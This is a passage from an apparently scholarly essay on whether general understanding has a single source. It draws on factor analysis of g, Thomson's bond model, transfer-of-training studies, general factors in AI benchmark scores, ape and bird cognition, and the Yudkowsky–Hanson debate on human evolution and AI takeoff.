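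If the theory is right, someone who loses to a machine may well have a picture of the subject that is better in one respect, because other people can learn that picture. This can be valuable even if the machine's model predicts more accurately and covers more cases.

### Different kinds of understanding

A single scale of understanding may be too simple. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that there are different modes of understanding, suited to different problems as different species are suited to different environments. People typically rely on simple causal models that they can learn from little data, while language models rely on enormous numbers of statistical correlations. Mitchell and Krakauer expected the statistical mode to be better for problems that need a vast store of recorded knowledge, and the causal mode to be better where knowledge is limited and causes are clear. That expectation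 looks less secure now that AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems whose answers nobody had recorded. But there could still be two modes even if both can solve the same problems.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. They reject a single scale for it because they think any choice of how much each goal and environment counts would be arbitrary. Suppose one system scores 90 for diagnosing illness and 40 for finding its way around a city, and another scores 60 for both. If the two tasks count equally, the first system averages 65 and ranks above the second. If finding the way counts double, the first system averages about 57 and ranks below it.

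Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines strengths and weaknesses in ways that people are not used to. For example, engineers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody would notice, yet make an image-recognition program misidentify what is in it. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the program understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that people lack general intelligence. They also think a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI system has broad abilities.

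Any ranking of two systems is arbitrary when each is better at something. But if one is at least as good as the other at everything and better at some things, it ranks higher however we weight the tasks. A single number would also lose little information if abilities mostly rose and fell together, which is a statistical question. Even if no single scale fits, there could still be a general mechanism, because one mechanism for building models could produce very uneven abilities if it had much more data about some subjects than others.

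### From one subject to the big picture

A good model of a subject gives an overview of it, so it is a big picture in one ordinary sense. It provides breadth only if it connects with models of other subjects. On Wayne Riggs's account, understanding a subject already includes some of this breadth, because it involves seeing what role the subject plays "in the larger scheme of things".

The compression test can measure one kind of connection between subjects, because it can be applied to data from several at once. Newton's laws compress a record of planets, tides and comets better than Kepler's do, because one short set of laws accounts for all of them. If two subjects have nothing in common, a model of both is as long as the two separate models together, and someone who has mastered both has two separate pictures rather than one bigger one.

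But people can also connect subjects that share no laws, as the juror did in using astronomy to assess a witness. Someone can have a good model of each subject and still be unable to bring them together when a case requires it.

A model also leaves out the evaluative part of judging what matters. The compression test can show that a rule about rain saves space, but it can't show that anyone should care about rain.

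Even if understanding grows by degrees, separate models could join up at some threshold. *Autocatalytic networks in cognition and the origin of culture* (2017) develops a proposal by the psychologist Liane Gabora that items in memory can link up into a single view of the world. She based it on Stuart Kauffman's theory of how life began, in which a set of molecules can sustain itself once enough of them help to produce one another. The less likely any one molecule is to help produce another, the larger the set has to be.

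The change can be sudden, as it is in a simple network where any two ideas have a one in 1,000 chance of being linked. With 500 ideas, each has about half a link on average, and there are only small, separate clusters. With 2,000 ideas, each has about two links on average, and roughly 80% of the ideas belong to a single cluster. This large cluster starts to form at around 1,000 ideas, although the ideas added at that point are no different from the others. Ideas do not link up at random, so this does not show that minds have such a threshold. If minds do have one, the difference between having a connected view and lacking one would be superficial in Adler's sense, because a difference in the number of ideas and links would explain it.

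Sudden improvements in test scores are weak evidence of a threshold, because the scoring method can make steadier progress look sudden. In one set of results that Krakauer and colleagues discuss, a language model with 6 billion adjustable numbers got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. An answer counted as right only if every digit was right. If each answer has three digits and errors in them are independent, these scores correspond to getting about 22%, 43% and 93% of individual digits right, which is a steadier improvement. Researchers still disagree about how many of the reported sudden improvements disappear when they measure performance more finely.

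Krakauer and colleagues argue that a real threshold requires the system to reorganise internally in a way that allows a simpler description of what it does. Something like this can happen in small neural networks, which sometimes memorise their training examples for a long time and then abruptly begin to solve new ones. Beckmann and Queloz report that the networks usually become simpler inside as this happens. But these networks were each learning a single task, so the change does not show that models of different subjects become connected in the same way.

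## Whether human abilities have one common source

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. Later psychologists found the same pattern across many tests and populations. Spearman explained it by proposing a single general ability, which he called *g*, that people use to some extent on every test. If such an ability exists, it is an obvious candidate for the source of big-picture understanding.

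### How psychologists extract g

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they show no such tendency. Suppose that thousands of people take four tests, and that their scores correlate like this:

| | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Telling pitches apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.48 | 0.40 |
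| Mental rotation | | | 0.30 |

Factor analysis gives each test a number, called its loading on *g*, chosen so that multiplying the loadings of any two tests gives the correlation between them. The square of vocabulary's loading must be 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48, which is 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. Dividing vocabulary's three correlations by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.6 for mental rotation and 0.5 for pitch. The two remaining correlations can be used to check the fit. Arithmetic and pitch should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, and rotation and pitch at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Both match the table, so one factor fits it exactly.

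A test's squared loading is the share of the variation in its scores that is associated with variation in *g*. The average in this example is about 52%. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the usual figure for real intelligence tests at 40% to 60%. Real correlations are less regular than those in the table, and *g versus c* notes that some intelligence test items have zero or negative correlations with others.

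Still, *g* doesn't depend much on which tests are used. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that when psychologists extract *g* from two independently constructed sets of tests, the results correlate at more than 0.95. The *g* factor also predicts how well people do at school and at work.

None of this establishes what *g* is. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) contrast a set of cheap thermometers with an economic index. The thermometers roughly agree because the temperature affects all their readings. An index also summarises many figures in one number, but it doesn't cause any of them. A single factor fits the data equally well in both cases.

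Correlations also reflect only the differences between people. If every car in a race had the same engine, the engine would explain none of the differences in their times, although no car could move without it. If all humans had Deutsch's capacity to create explanations, and had it equally, it would not show up in the correlations either. So whether *g* is real or an illusion doesn't settle whether people have a universal capacity.

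### The same correlations without a general ability

Spearman's most persistent critic was the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who argued from 1916 onwards that *g* might be a mathematical phenomenon and not a psychological one. In Thomson's model, as described in *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025), the mind contains a very large number of small abilities, which he called bonds. People differ in each bond, and someone's strength in one doesn't predict their strength in any other. Each test draws on a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those bonds.

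Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, of which the vocabulary test draws on 81%, arithmetic 64%, mental rotation 36% and pitch 25%. Vocabulary uses 8,100 bonds and arithmetic 6,400. Because each test draws at random, about 64% of the bonds that vocabulary uses will also be among those that arithmetic uses, which makes 5,184 in common. If a test uses a share p<sub>1</sub> of the N bonds and another uses a share p<sub>2</sub>, the expected correlation between them is

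p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>N ÷ √(p<sub>1</sub>N × p<sub>2</sub>N) = √(p<sub>1</sub>p<sub>2</sub>)

For vocabulary and arithmetic this is 5,184 ÷ 7,200, or 0.72. The same formula gives 0.54 for vocabulary and rotation, 0.45 for vocabulary and pitch, 0.48 for arithmetic and rotation, 0.40 for arithmetic and pitch, and 0.30 for rotation and pitch. These six values are the correlations in the table, and one factor fits them exactly, even though people in Thomson's model have thousands of small, unrelated abilities and no general one.

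The factor in this analysis is the total strength of a person's bonds. This total correlates with the four tests at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the loadings we calculated. People with a high total tend to do better at everything, but they don't have an ingredient that others lack. Thomson once compared such factors to a cost-of-living index.

*Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of Thomson's model with Spearman's and calls the two "statistically indistinguishable", although they imply very different things about the brain. So no amount of test-score data will show which model is right.

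Tredoux objects that Thomson's model merely divides *g* into parts and assumes the parts, since any bond can contribute to any test and each bond is therefore a small piece of general ability. This is true, but it matters less than Tredoux suggests. The view that general thought is a capacity of its own kind requires a single capacity, and many unrelated abilities are not a single capacity, even if each is useful for many things.

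Tredoux's better objection is that hard problems have parts that must be done in the right order. Using more bonds doesn't help unless something divides up the work and combines the results, and Thomson never explained what does this. Fodor raised the same problem of selection against Cosmides and Tooby. A selector could be another learned skill, but Thomson's model doesn't contain one.

Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two defenders of *g*, looked for evidence against Thomson's theory in the pattern of loadings on *g*. If tests correlate because they draw on the same small abilities, complicated tests should have high loadings and very simple tests should have low ones. But some very simple tests also have high loadings. Van der Maas and colleagues are not sure these findings are reliable.

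In a more recent theory, by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, the overlap between tests is less random. They think each test uses some processes specific to its subject, such as those for handling words or shapes, and some general processes for controlling attention and keeping track of a goal. Many tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of the general processes. In this theory, *g* is a summary of how well the general processes work, not a further ability.

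### Abilities that help each other grow

Test scores could also correlate because abilities help each other develop. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and a child who reasons well can work out the meanings of more new words. Van der Maas and colleagues call this mutualism and borrowed the mathematics from models of species that benefit from one another.

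In their model each ability *x* grows towards a limit *K*, which depends on a person's genes and environment, and gets an extra push from each of the other abilities. It stops growing when

x<sub>i</sub> = K<sub>i</sub> + the sum of M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub> over all the other abilities

where M<sub>ij</sub> is how strongly ability *j* helps ability *i*. Suppose there are only two abilities, vocabulary and reasoning, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.2. If a child's limit is 100 for both, both will end up at 125. If the limit for vocabulary is 120 instead, vocabulary will reach about 146 and reasoning about 129. The child reasons better only because of having more words. Across a population in which the two limits are equally variable and completely unrelated, the finished abilities will correlate at about 0.38.

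The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that if abilities correlate because they strengthen each other, the correlations should start out weak and grow during childhood, whereas *g* seems to be stable from age three. Van der Maas and a colleague replied that his main premise was wrong. The dispute remains unsettled, but the model proves that the correlations could arise without a common source.

### A general factor in AI systems

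Researchers have recently run the same analysis on AI systems, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) in place of tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The twelve benchmarks included tests of academic knowledge, scientific coding and following instructions, as well as four that imitated paid professional work. Across the 96 model versions with scores on all twelve, every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average, and a standard rule for choosing the number of factors gave one. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared.

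Other researchers got similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks, though its scores came from the same leaderboard as Zhu's. Krakauer, who collected scores from developers' reports and other evaluations, found that one component explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. By this measure, AI systems have a stronger general factor than people do.

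Correlations between AI models' scores on different benchmarks are only limited evidence that the abilities have a common source. A newer model has usually had more computation, more data and better training methods than an older one, and these improve its scores on nearly every benchmark at once. Similarly, if children aged five to fifteen all took the same tests, their scores for reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball would correlate strongly with one another and with the size of their feet, because all of these increase with age. People who take an intelligence test together are much more alike than GPT-3.5 and a model released three years later.

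The data fit this explanation fairly well. In Zhu's sample, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the general factor. When Zhu adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the sample was too small to rule out no fall at all. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, and the share fell from 90% to 77%. Model size also matters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models in which the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. Zhu describes an analysis by Kearns in which adjusting for scale lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

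Adjusting for date and size shrinks the general factor but doesn't eliminate it. What remains could be a general ability, but it could also reflect other differences, such as how much skill and money a developer has. Developers also know which benchmarks people watch and try to do well on all of them.

Scale would be a real common source of the models' abilities, which fits the view that general ability comes from more knowledge and computing power. But scale could explain the differences between models without each model having a single mechanism for all its abilities. Han and colleagues found that language models use largely separate sets of neurons for different domains. AI systems therefore seem to combine a very strong general factor with specialised internal parts. This is the best evidence so far that the two can coexist, so we should not infer a single general mechanism in people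 from their weaker general factor.

The AI studies also found some structure beyond the general factor. After Krakauer removed that factor, scores on competition mathematics and advanced science questions were still positively correlated, as were scores on school arithmetic and coding. Krakauer stresses that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, but this is weak evidence of a trade-off between abilities, because subtracting a component on which all five benchmarks count about equally forces the average close to −0.25 for any set of models. Zhu predicted a model's score on each professional benchmark from its other scores, and three factors worked slightly better than a single average, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%.

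Krakauer suggests that the general factor is breaking up as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released from September 2024. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, and the comparable share in Zhu's later, much larger sample was 79%.

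In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) prefer not to assume a hidden trait called intelligence. They show that people do not reliably prefer answers from models that score higher on ARC, Chollet's set of puzzles, and they propose measuring directly how reliably a model performs and across how wide a range of tasks. This is sensible advice for choosing a model, but it does not explain why some systems perform well across a wider range of tasks than others.

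### Whether practice at one thing helps with another

Correlations cannot distinguish one general ability from many overlapping ones, so psychologists have tried changing people's abilities instead. If all mental tasks depend on one capacity, and practice strengthens that capacity, then practicing any demanding task should improve performance on all the others.

In 1901, when many teachers still believed that Latin trained the mind in general, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested whether practice at one task improves performance on others. They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles until they were good at it, then tested them on rectangles of other sizes and on other shapes. The practice helped much less with these, although the tasks were nearly the same. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that learning transfers from one task to another only to the extent that the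 two share elements.

The psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed in 1980 that people can fail to transfer an idea even when they have just learned it. They used a puzzle about a doctor whose patient has a stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong enough to destroy tissue only where they meet. About 10% of students thought of this unaided.

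Other students first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. A large force would set off mines on the roads, but small groups could pass safely, so the general sent small groups down many roads to arrive together. About 30% of these students solved the tumour puzzle. When the experimenters told students that the story might help, about 75% solved it.

So nearly half the students knew the principle and could apply it to medicine, but didn't notice that it was relevant until somebody told them, which is a failure of breadth. Fodor's juror made this kind of connection without a hint when applying astronomy to a burglary, but most of these students could not, even minutes after reading the story. People can make such connections, but the experiment suggests that they miss many of them, and they aren't aware of the ones they miss.

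### Chess, music and memory training

Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, combined the available studies and found that chess players scored half a standard deviation, or about 7.5 IQ points, higher than other people on tests of general cognitive ability. Stronger players also did better than weaker ones. But this could be because clever people are more likely to take up chess and succeed at it. To find out whether chess makes people cleverer, researchers have to teach it to some children and compare them with children who weren't taught it.

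Sala and Gobet combined experiments of this kind on chess, on music, and on exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Transfer to a similar task is near transfer, and transfer to a very different one, as from chess to reading, is far transfer. The effects on other abilities and school subjects, in standard deviations, were:

| Training | All experiments | Compared with children who had no special activity | Compared with children who had a different activity |
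|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not reported separately | 0.10 (one experiment) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The last column is the most informative because it compares the trained children with children who started a different new activity. Any new and exciting activity may make children try harder on the tests afterwards or expect to do better. This comparison removes that advantage, and most of the effect disappears. But near transfer remained, with children who trained their working memory improving on other memory tasks by 0.44 standard deviations.

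Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, repeated the analysis on a larger scale, with nearly 22,000 participants of all ages, and added video games and physically active games. The average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations, or 1.8 IQ points. It fell to 0.00 when they kept only experiments with an active comparison group and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. They found no sign that any kind of training worked better than the rest, and the results differed no more than chance would produce.

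Sala and Gobet's conclusion that "far-transfer effects do not exist" has been disputed, mainly over music. *Cognitive enrichment through art* cites a later analysis by Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues, who objected that only a third of the music studies Sala and Gobet had used were randomised trials of learning an instrument. Among children learning an instrument, they found an average benefit of 0.26 standard deviations. The children improved in literacy, short-term memory and spatial skills, among other things, but not in mathematics or general intelligence. Even if this result holds up, it is not what we would expect if music lessons strengthened one capacity that everything depends on.

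### Schooling

Schooling is the main exception to these disappointing results. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 sets of data on more than 600,000 people. Children who do well on intelligence tests tend to stay at school longer, so the researchers used only studies with some way of separating the effect of schooling from its cause. There were three kinds:

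| Design | Gain in IQ points from one more year of education |
|---|---|
| Compare people who had the same scores as children but later spent different lengths of time in education | 1.2 |
| Compare people before and after a government raised the school-leaving age | 2.1 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school | 5.2 |

The largest figure is the least useful here. It comes from children who were still at school, and nobody had checked whether the gains lasted. Some of the tests covered things that schools teach directly, and gains were 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. The smallest figure may be too high. Childhood tests are imperfect, so of two people with the same score at eleven, the one who goes on to university was probably already a little abler. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*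 reports that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks when researchers allow for this. The studies of changes in the law avoid both problems and support a gain of about two points per year of education, which persisted in people tested in their seventies.

More recent studies also find broad benefits from schooling. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, compared children aged nine to eleven with different amounts of schooling and found gains in working memory and in solving unfamiliar problems, as well as in knowledge. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* used changes in the school-leaving age to link longer schooling to better navigation in a video game, a skill that schools rarely teach.

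But a higher score on an intelligence test does not necessarily mean an increase in *g*. If schooling raised *g*, it should raise scores on all the tests, and most on those most strongly correlated with *g*. If it taught separate skills, the gains could follow any pattern. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, compared these possibilities using 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age eleven and took ten different tests at about seventy. After adjustment for scores at eleven, people with more education did better on seven of the ten tests, and the pattern of gains fitted separate skills better than an increase in *g*. The study covered only one group of people, who were not randomly assigned to more or less schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob said the studies they combined could not settle the question, because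 nearly all looked at single tests.

Schooling also differs greatly from a course of memory exercises. It lasts for years, covers many subjects, and gives children constant practice at sitting still, following written instructions and answering questions just because someone asks. *The cultural construction of "executive function"* compared children from Britain and Bolivia with schooled and unschooled children from Kunene, a rural region of southern Africa, and concluded that some standard tests of mental control measure skills particular to schooled societies. If so, a year at school may raise scores on many tests by near transfer to each, without any far transfer.

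### What weak transfer implies

Weak far transfer is what we should expect if competence consists mostly of knowledge, since the patterns of pieces a chess player has memorized don't help with fractions. On this view, someone who wants to understand many subjects has to study each of them, and schooling works because it makes children do so.

It also fits mutualism. In the example with two abilities, raising the limit for vocabulary by 20 points raised vocabulary by about 21 points but reasoning by only about 4. With many abilities, even weaker links are enough to produce the correlations psychologists observe, and a few weeks of training in one ability would have too small an effect on the others to detect.

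Thomson's model does not by itself explain why practice at telling pitches apart doesn't improve vocabulary. If practice strengthened all 2,500 bonds that the pitch test uses, vocabulary should improve a great deal, because it uses about 2,025 of the same bonds. A defender of Thomson has to say that practice mostly adds new, specific skills and leaves the bonds as they were.

But a defender of *g* can say the same thing, because a capacity can be general without being easy to train. Being tall helps people play basketball, reach high shelves and see over a crowd, but practicing these things doesn't make an adult taller. Spearman thought that education strongly influenced specific abilities but had "little if any" influence on *g*. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence has a similar consequence.

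This is a good reply, and it means the training experiments show only that people can't strengthen a general capacity by practicing chess or music, not that no such capacity exists. But it also rules out the most direct way of showing that the capacity exists. Defenders of a general capacity need to find something else that changes it, and then show that all the abilities that depend on it change together. Brain damage is one possibility, but van der Maas and colleagues note that it sometimes impairs a single ability without affecting the others.

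For people who identify understanding with well-organised knowledge, the tumour puzzle is more revealing than the averages. The students already had the knowledge they needed, but they needed a one-sentence prompt to connect it to the problem. Training that only adds knowledge or exercises memory would not have supplied that connection. Searle's argument has no bearing on transfer, since it concerns what understanding is and not how people acquire skills.

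In research on *g*, narrow skill and general ability are positively correlated. Chess players do better than other people on tests of general ability, and the strongest players do best. This gives little support to someone who loses to a specialist and claims to see the big picture. That claim would be easier to believe if people gained narrow skill by giving up general ability, so that the winner at chess was likely to be worse at everything else.

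## Whether human minds are enlarged ape minds

Research on *g* compares people with one another, so it can't detect an ability that everyone has equally, but comparing people with other species can. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated some six million years ago, and since then the human line has invented law, algebra and spacecraft. It is the only natural case we know of in which general understanding appeared. If human minds are ape minds with more of everything, big-picture understanding probably comes from having enough of ordinary abilities, but if evolution had to add something new, it may have a mechanism of its own.

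Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Penn (2011), in *why are we so odd?!*, quotes him as nonetheless calling the difference "enormous" and adding that it would still be immense if an ape had improved as much as dogs have since they were wolves. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that Darwin was wrong and that human minds can do something no other animal's can.

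### Relations between relations

Many animals can tell that two objects look alike. Penn and his co-authors think that only people can see that two relations are alike when the objects they connect are not. Preschool children understand that a bird's relation to its nest is like a dog's relation to its doghouse, although birds don't look like dogs. The students who used the fortress story to solve the tumour puzzle did something similar. This ability is a good candidate for the source of breadth, because it lets people use what they know about one subject in another.

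Psychologists test animals for a simple form of analogical reasoning with a task called relational matching-to-sample. The animal sees a sample pair, such as two circles, and must choose between a pair of triangles and a pair made up of a square and a cross. The triangles are correct because they match each other, as the circles do. If the sample is a circle and a star, the correct choice is the pair of different shapes. No shape in the sample appears among the choices, so the animal can't find the answer by looking for a shape it has just seen.

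Apes can do relational matching. Penn and colleagues report that chimpanzees with some experience of using tokens as symbols passed the test, as did three orangutans and a gorilla with no such training. Monkeys find it harder. *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons* (Fagot and Thompson, 2011) reports that six of 29 baboons learned the task, and five of those six could then do it with new shapes.

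Two hooded crows matched pairs of shapes by how the shapes in each pair were related, without any training on that task. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, had taught them only to pick the card that matched a sample in colour, shape or number. The crows then saw cards with pairs of shapes, and on some trials a card could match the sample only in the relation between its two shapes. They got a mealworm on those trials whichever card they chose, so the reward couldn't teach them the answer. In their first sessions with each kind of pair, they chose the matching relation 56 times out of 72. Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues, in *Analogical reasoning in amazons*, found the same ability in parrots.

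Penn and colleagues object that an animal could pass without thinking about relations. It could judge how much variety there is in the sample and pick the choice with a similar amount. Researchers measure this variety as entropy, which is zero if all the pictures are the same, one bit for two different pictures and four bits for sixteen. In *Discriminating the relation between relations*, Fagot, Wasserman and Young taught two baboons to match displays of sixteen pictures. When the experimenters cut the sample to two pictures, the baboons did as well as before if the pictures were the same but fell to chance if they were different. We would expect this if the baboons were judging variety, since one bit is much harder than four to tell from zero. The change hardly affected people's performance.

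Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013), in *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, tested this objection directly. They showed eight baboons and eight people samples of four shapes, some of them mixed, and let them choose between four identical shapes and four different ones:

| Sample | Entropy in bits | Closer in variety to |
|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 0 | all the same |
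| AAAB | 0.81 | all the same |
| AABB | 1 | neither |
| AABC | 1.5 | all different |
| ABCD | 2 | all different |

An animal that matched by amount of variety would usually put AAAB with the identical shapes and would have to guess for AABB. The baboons and the people both matched AAAB and AABB with the different shapes more often than chance, so these baboons were not just choosing the nearest amount of variety.

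But they could have followed a simpler rule, such as checking whether any shape was out of place. That rule is enough to pass every experiment with pairs, including the one with the crows, and following it requires much less than seeing what nests and doghouses have in common. The best-known animal to have gone further is Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned a system of symbols and could complete analogies such as "lock is to key as tin is to tin opener". She was one animal with years of training, and researchers disagree about how she solved the analogies. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, adds that we don't know which early experiences lead children to think about relations, and that animals might do better if they had those experiences too.

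The animal experiments therefore weaken the claim that only people can compare relations, but people still do so across a far wider range of subjects than any other animal. Penn and colleagues also think the human ability can be explained. They describe it as a closer approximation to a computer that manipulates symbols, and think evolution grafted it onto an older kind of mind. In Adler's terms, the difference would be superficial.

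### A brain with more neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel looked for a difference in the brain itself. Brain weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons because the relation between the two varies across groups of mammals. So she dissolved brain tissue into a liquid and counted the cell nuclei in samples of it.

Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, report that the human brain weighs as much as expected for a primate brain with that many neurons. The share of its neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer where much of thinking happens, is also normal for a primate. The human brain stands out only for having more neurons in total than any other primate brain. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*, an article on brain development, puts the total at about three times that of gorillas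 and orangutans.

This fits Darwin's view well, but a count of neurons doesn't show how they are connected. A computer with three times as much memory may run the same program or a completely different one. Brain size is also an unreliable guide to ability across species. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that elephants and whales have much larger brains than people, and that brain size relative to body size doesn't explain how capuchin monkeys compare with gorillas. The counts show that general understanding did not require a brain outside the primate pattern, but not whether the extra neurons were enough.

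### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

If people simply have more of a general ability than apes, they should do better at everything. To test this, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward as it moved between hiding places. Others were social, such as working out what someone was trying and failing to do. The percentages of correct responses included these:

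| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using noise to find a reward | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution | 86 | 10 | 7 |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but children did about twice as well on the social ones. Tomasello and Moll (2010) conclude that people don't just have more computing power than apes. Herrmann and colleagues think evolution gave children special skills for learning from others, which children use to acquire the rest of human thought.

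The averages exaggerate a real contrast. Copying a solution counts for a third of the social score but was tested in only three trials. Without it, children would lead chimpanzees by about 20 percentage points instead of 38. The tie on physical tasks also depends heavily on the stick task, which each participant tried only once. On the other three tasks about causes, children averaged 80% and chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability might therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That would bring their view close to that of Penn and colleagues, who count hidden causes among the things that only people reason about.

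The study also compared toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average, and a general human advantage might appear only later, as the brain matures. The study shows that people's advantage in social learning appears early, but it doesn't show that this is their only advantage.

### Culture and the capacity for it

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks we give individual intelligence too much credit for human success. No one is clever enough to work out alone how to live in the Arctic or the Amazon. People manage because they inherit tools, recipes and rules that earlier generations improved, often without knowing why they work. For example, bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon eat, can release cyanide. Cooks there make it safe by grating, washing and boiling it and leaving part of it to stand for days, without needing to know any chemistry. Henrich infers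 that much of what looks like general intelligence is accumulated culture.

This applies to big-picture understanding as well. Someone who sees how wages, prices and interest rates affect each other is using concepts that took economists centuries to develop. In Henrich's view, a person with the same brain who was stranded in infancy without these concepts would understand very little. Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy similarly guessed that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from an ape's. Penn and colleagues quote this guess but disagree with it, and nobody can ethically test it.

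Culture can't accumulate in a species that is unable to absorb it. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with people but did not pick up human culture, so something in human children must make the difference. It could be a moderate improvement in copying rather than an ability to understand everything.

Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, explains how a small improvement could have a large effect. Suppose a skill passes from one person to the next, and each copy has a probability *p* of being good enough to pass on. The expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is

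1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

If each attempt to copy an invention has a 90% chance of success, the chain of copies lasts 10 attempts on average. At 95% it lasts 20, and at 99% it lasts 100. A species that copies slightly better than its rivals can therefore keep its inventions much longer and has more time to improve them. A difference of degree between individuals would then produce something like a difference in kind between their societies.

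Copying can't be the whole explanation, because people also have to understand some of what they copy to improve it. Social skill isn't enough either. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones, yet dogs have not built up a culture. Henrich argues that culture and brains grew together. As know-how accumulated, a large brain and skill at learning from others became more useful, and people with both added to the know-how. If he is right, the prior capacity was real but may have been small at first.

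### Three readings of the same gap

AI forecasters have argued about chimpanzees to work out whether a modest change to a machine could suddenly make it far more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks the human case shows that it could. In a discussion with the AI researcher Paul Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he pointed out that a limited number of genetic changes turned ape-like ancestors into humans. Evolution selected humans for tasks such as chipping hand axes and outwitting each other, but the same brains could later design nuclear power plants. Evolution cannot have added a separate ability for each new subject, so Yudkowsky inferred that it had found a compact set of mechanisms that work across many subjects.

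Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, also argued that most of the improvement was in the brain's algorithms. He thought evolution would have produced human intelligence much faster if enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough, because organ size can change quickly. He added that better algorithms could have let our ancestors do the same thinking with a smaller brain. Since their brains grew instead, he concluded that the better algorithms must have made extra neurons more valuable.

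The argument from speed is weak. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, by Yudkowsky's own figure. Herculano-Houzel and her co-authors suggest that energy limits the number of neurons in great apes and that our ancestors somehow overcame this limit. If so, brains may have grown slowly because food was scarce, not because better algorithms were hard to find.

The economist Robin Hanson drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011). He argued that people's main advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture. Language made culture more precise, and free hands gave people more use for it. Culture brings only small benefits until it has enough support, so a species that passes that threshold can leave its relatives far behind without any great change in how its brain works. He expected machines to become intelligent mostly by acquiring a lot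 of knowledge and computing power. According to the research group AI Impacts, he later attributed language and culture to several modest improvements in the brain.

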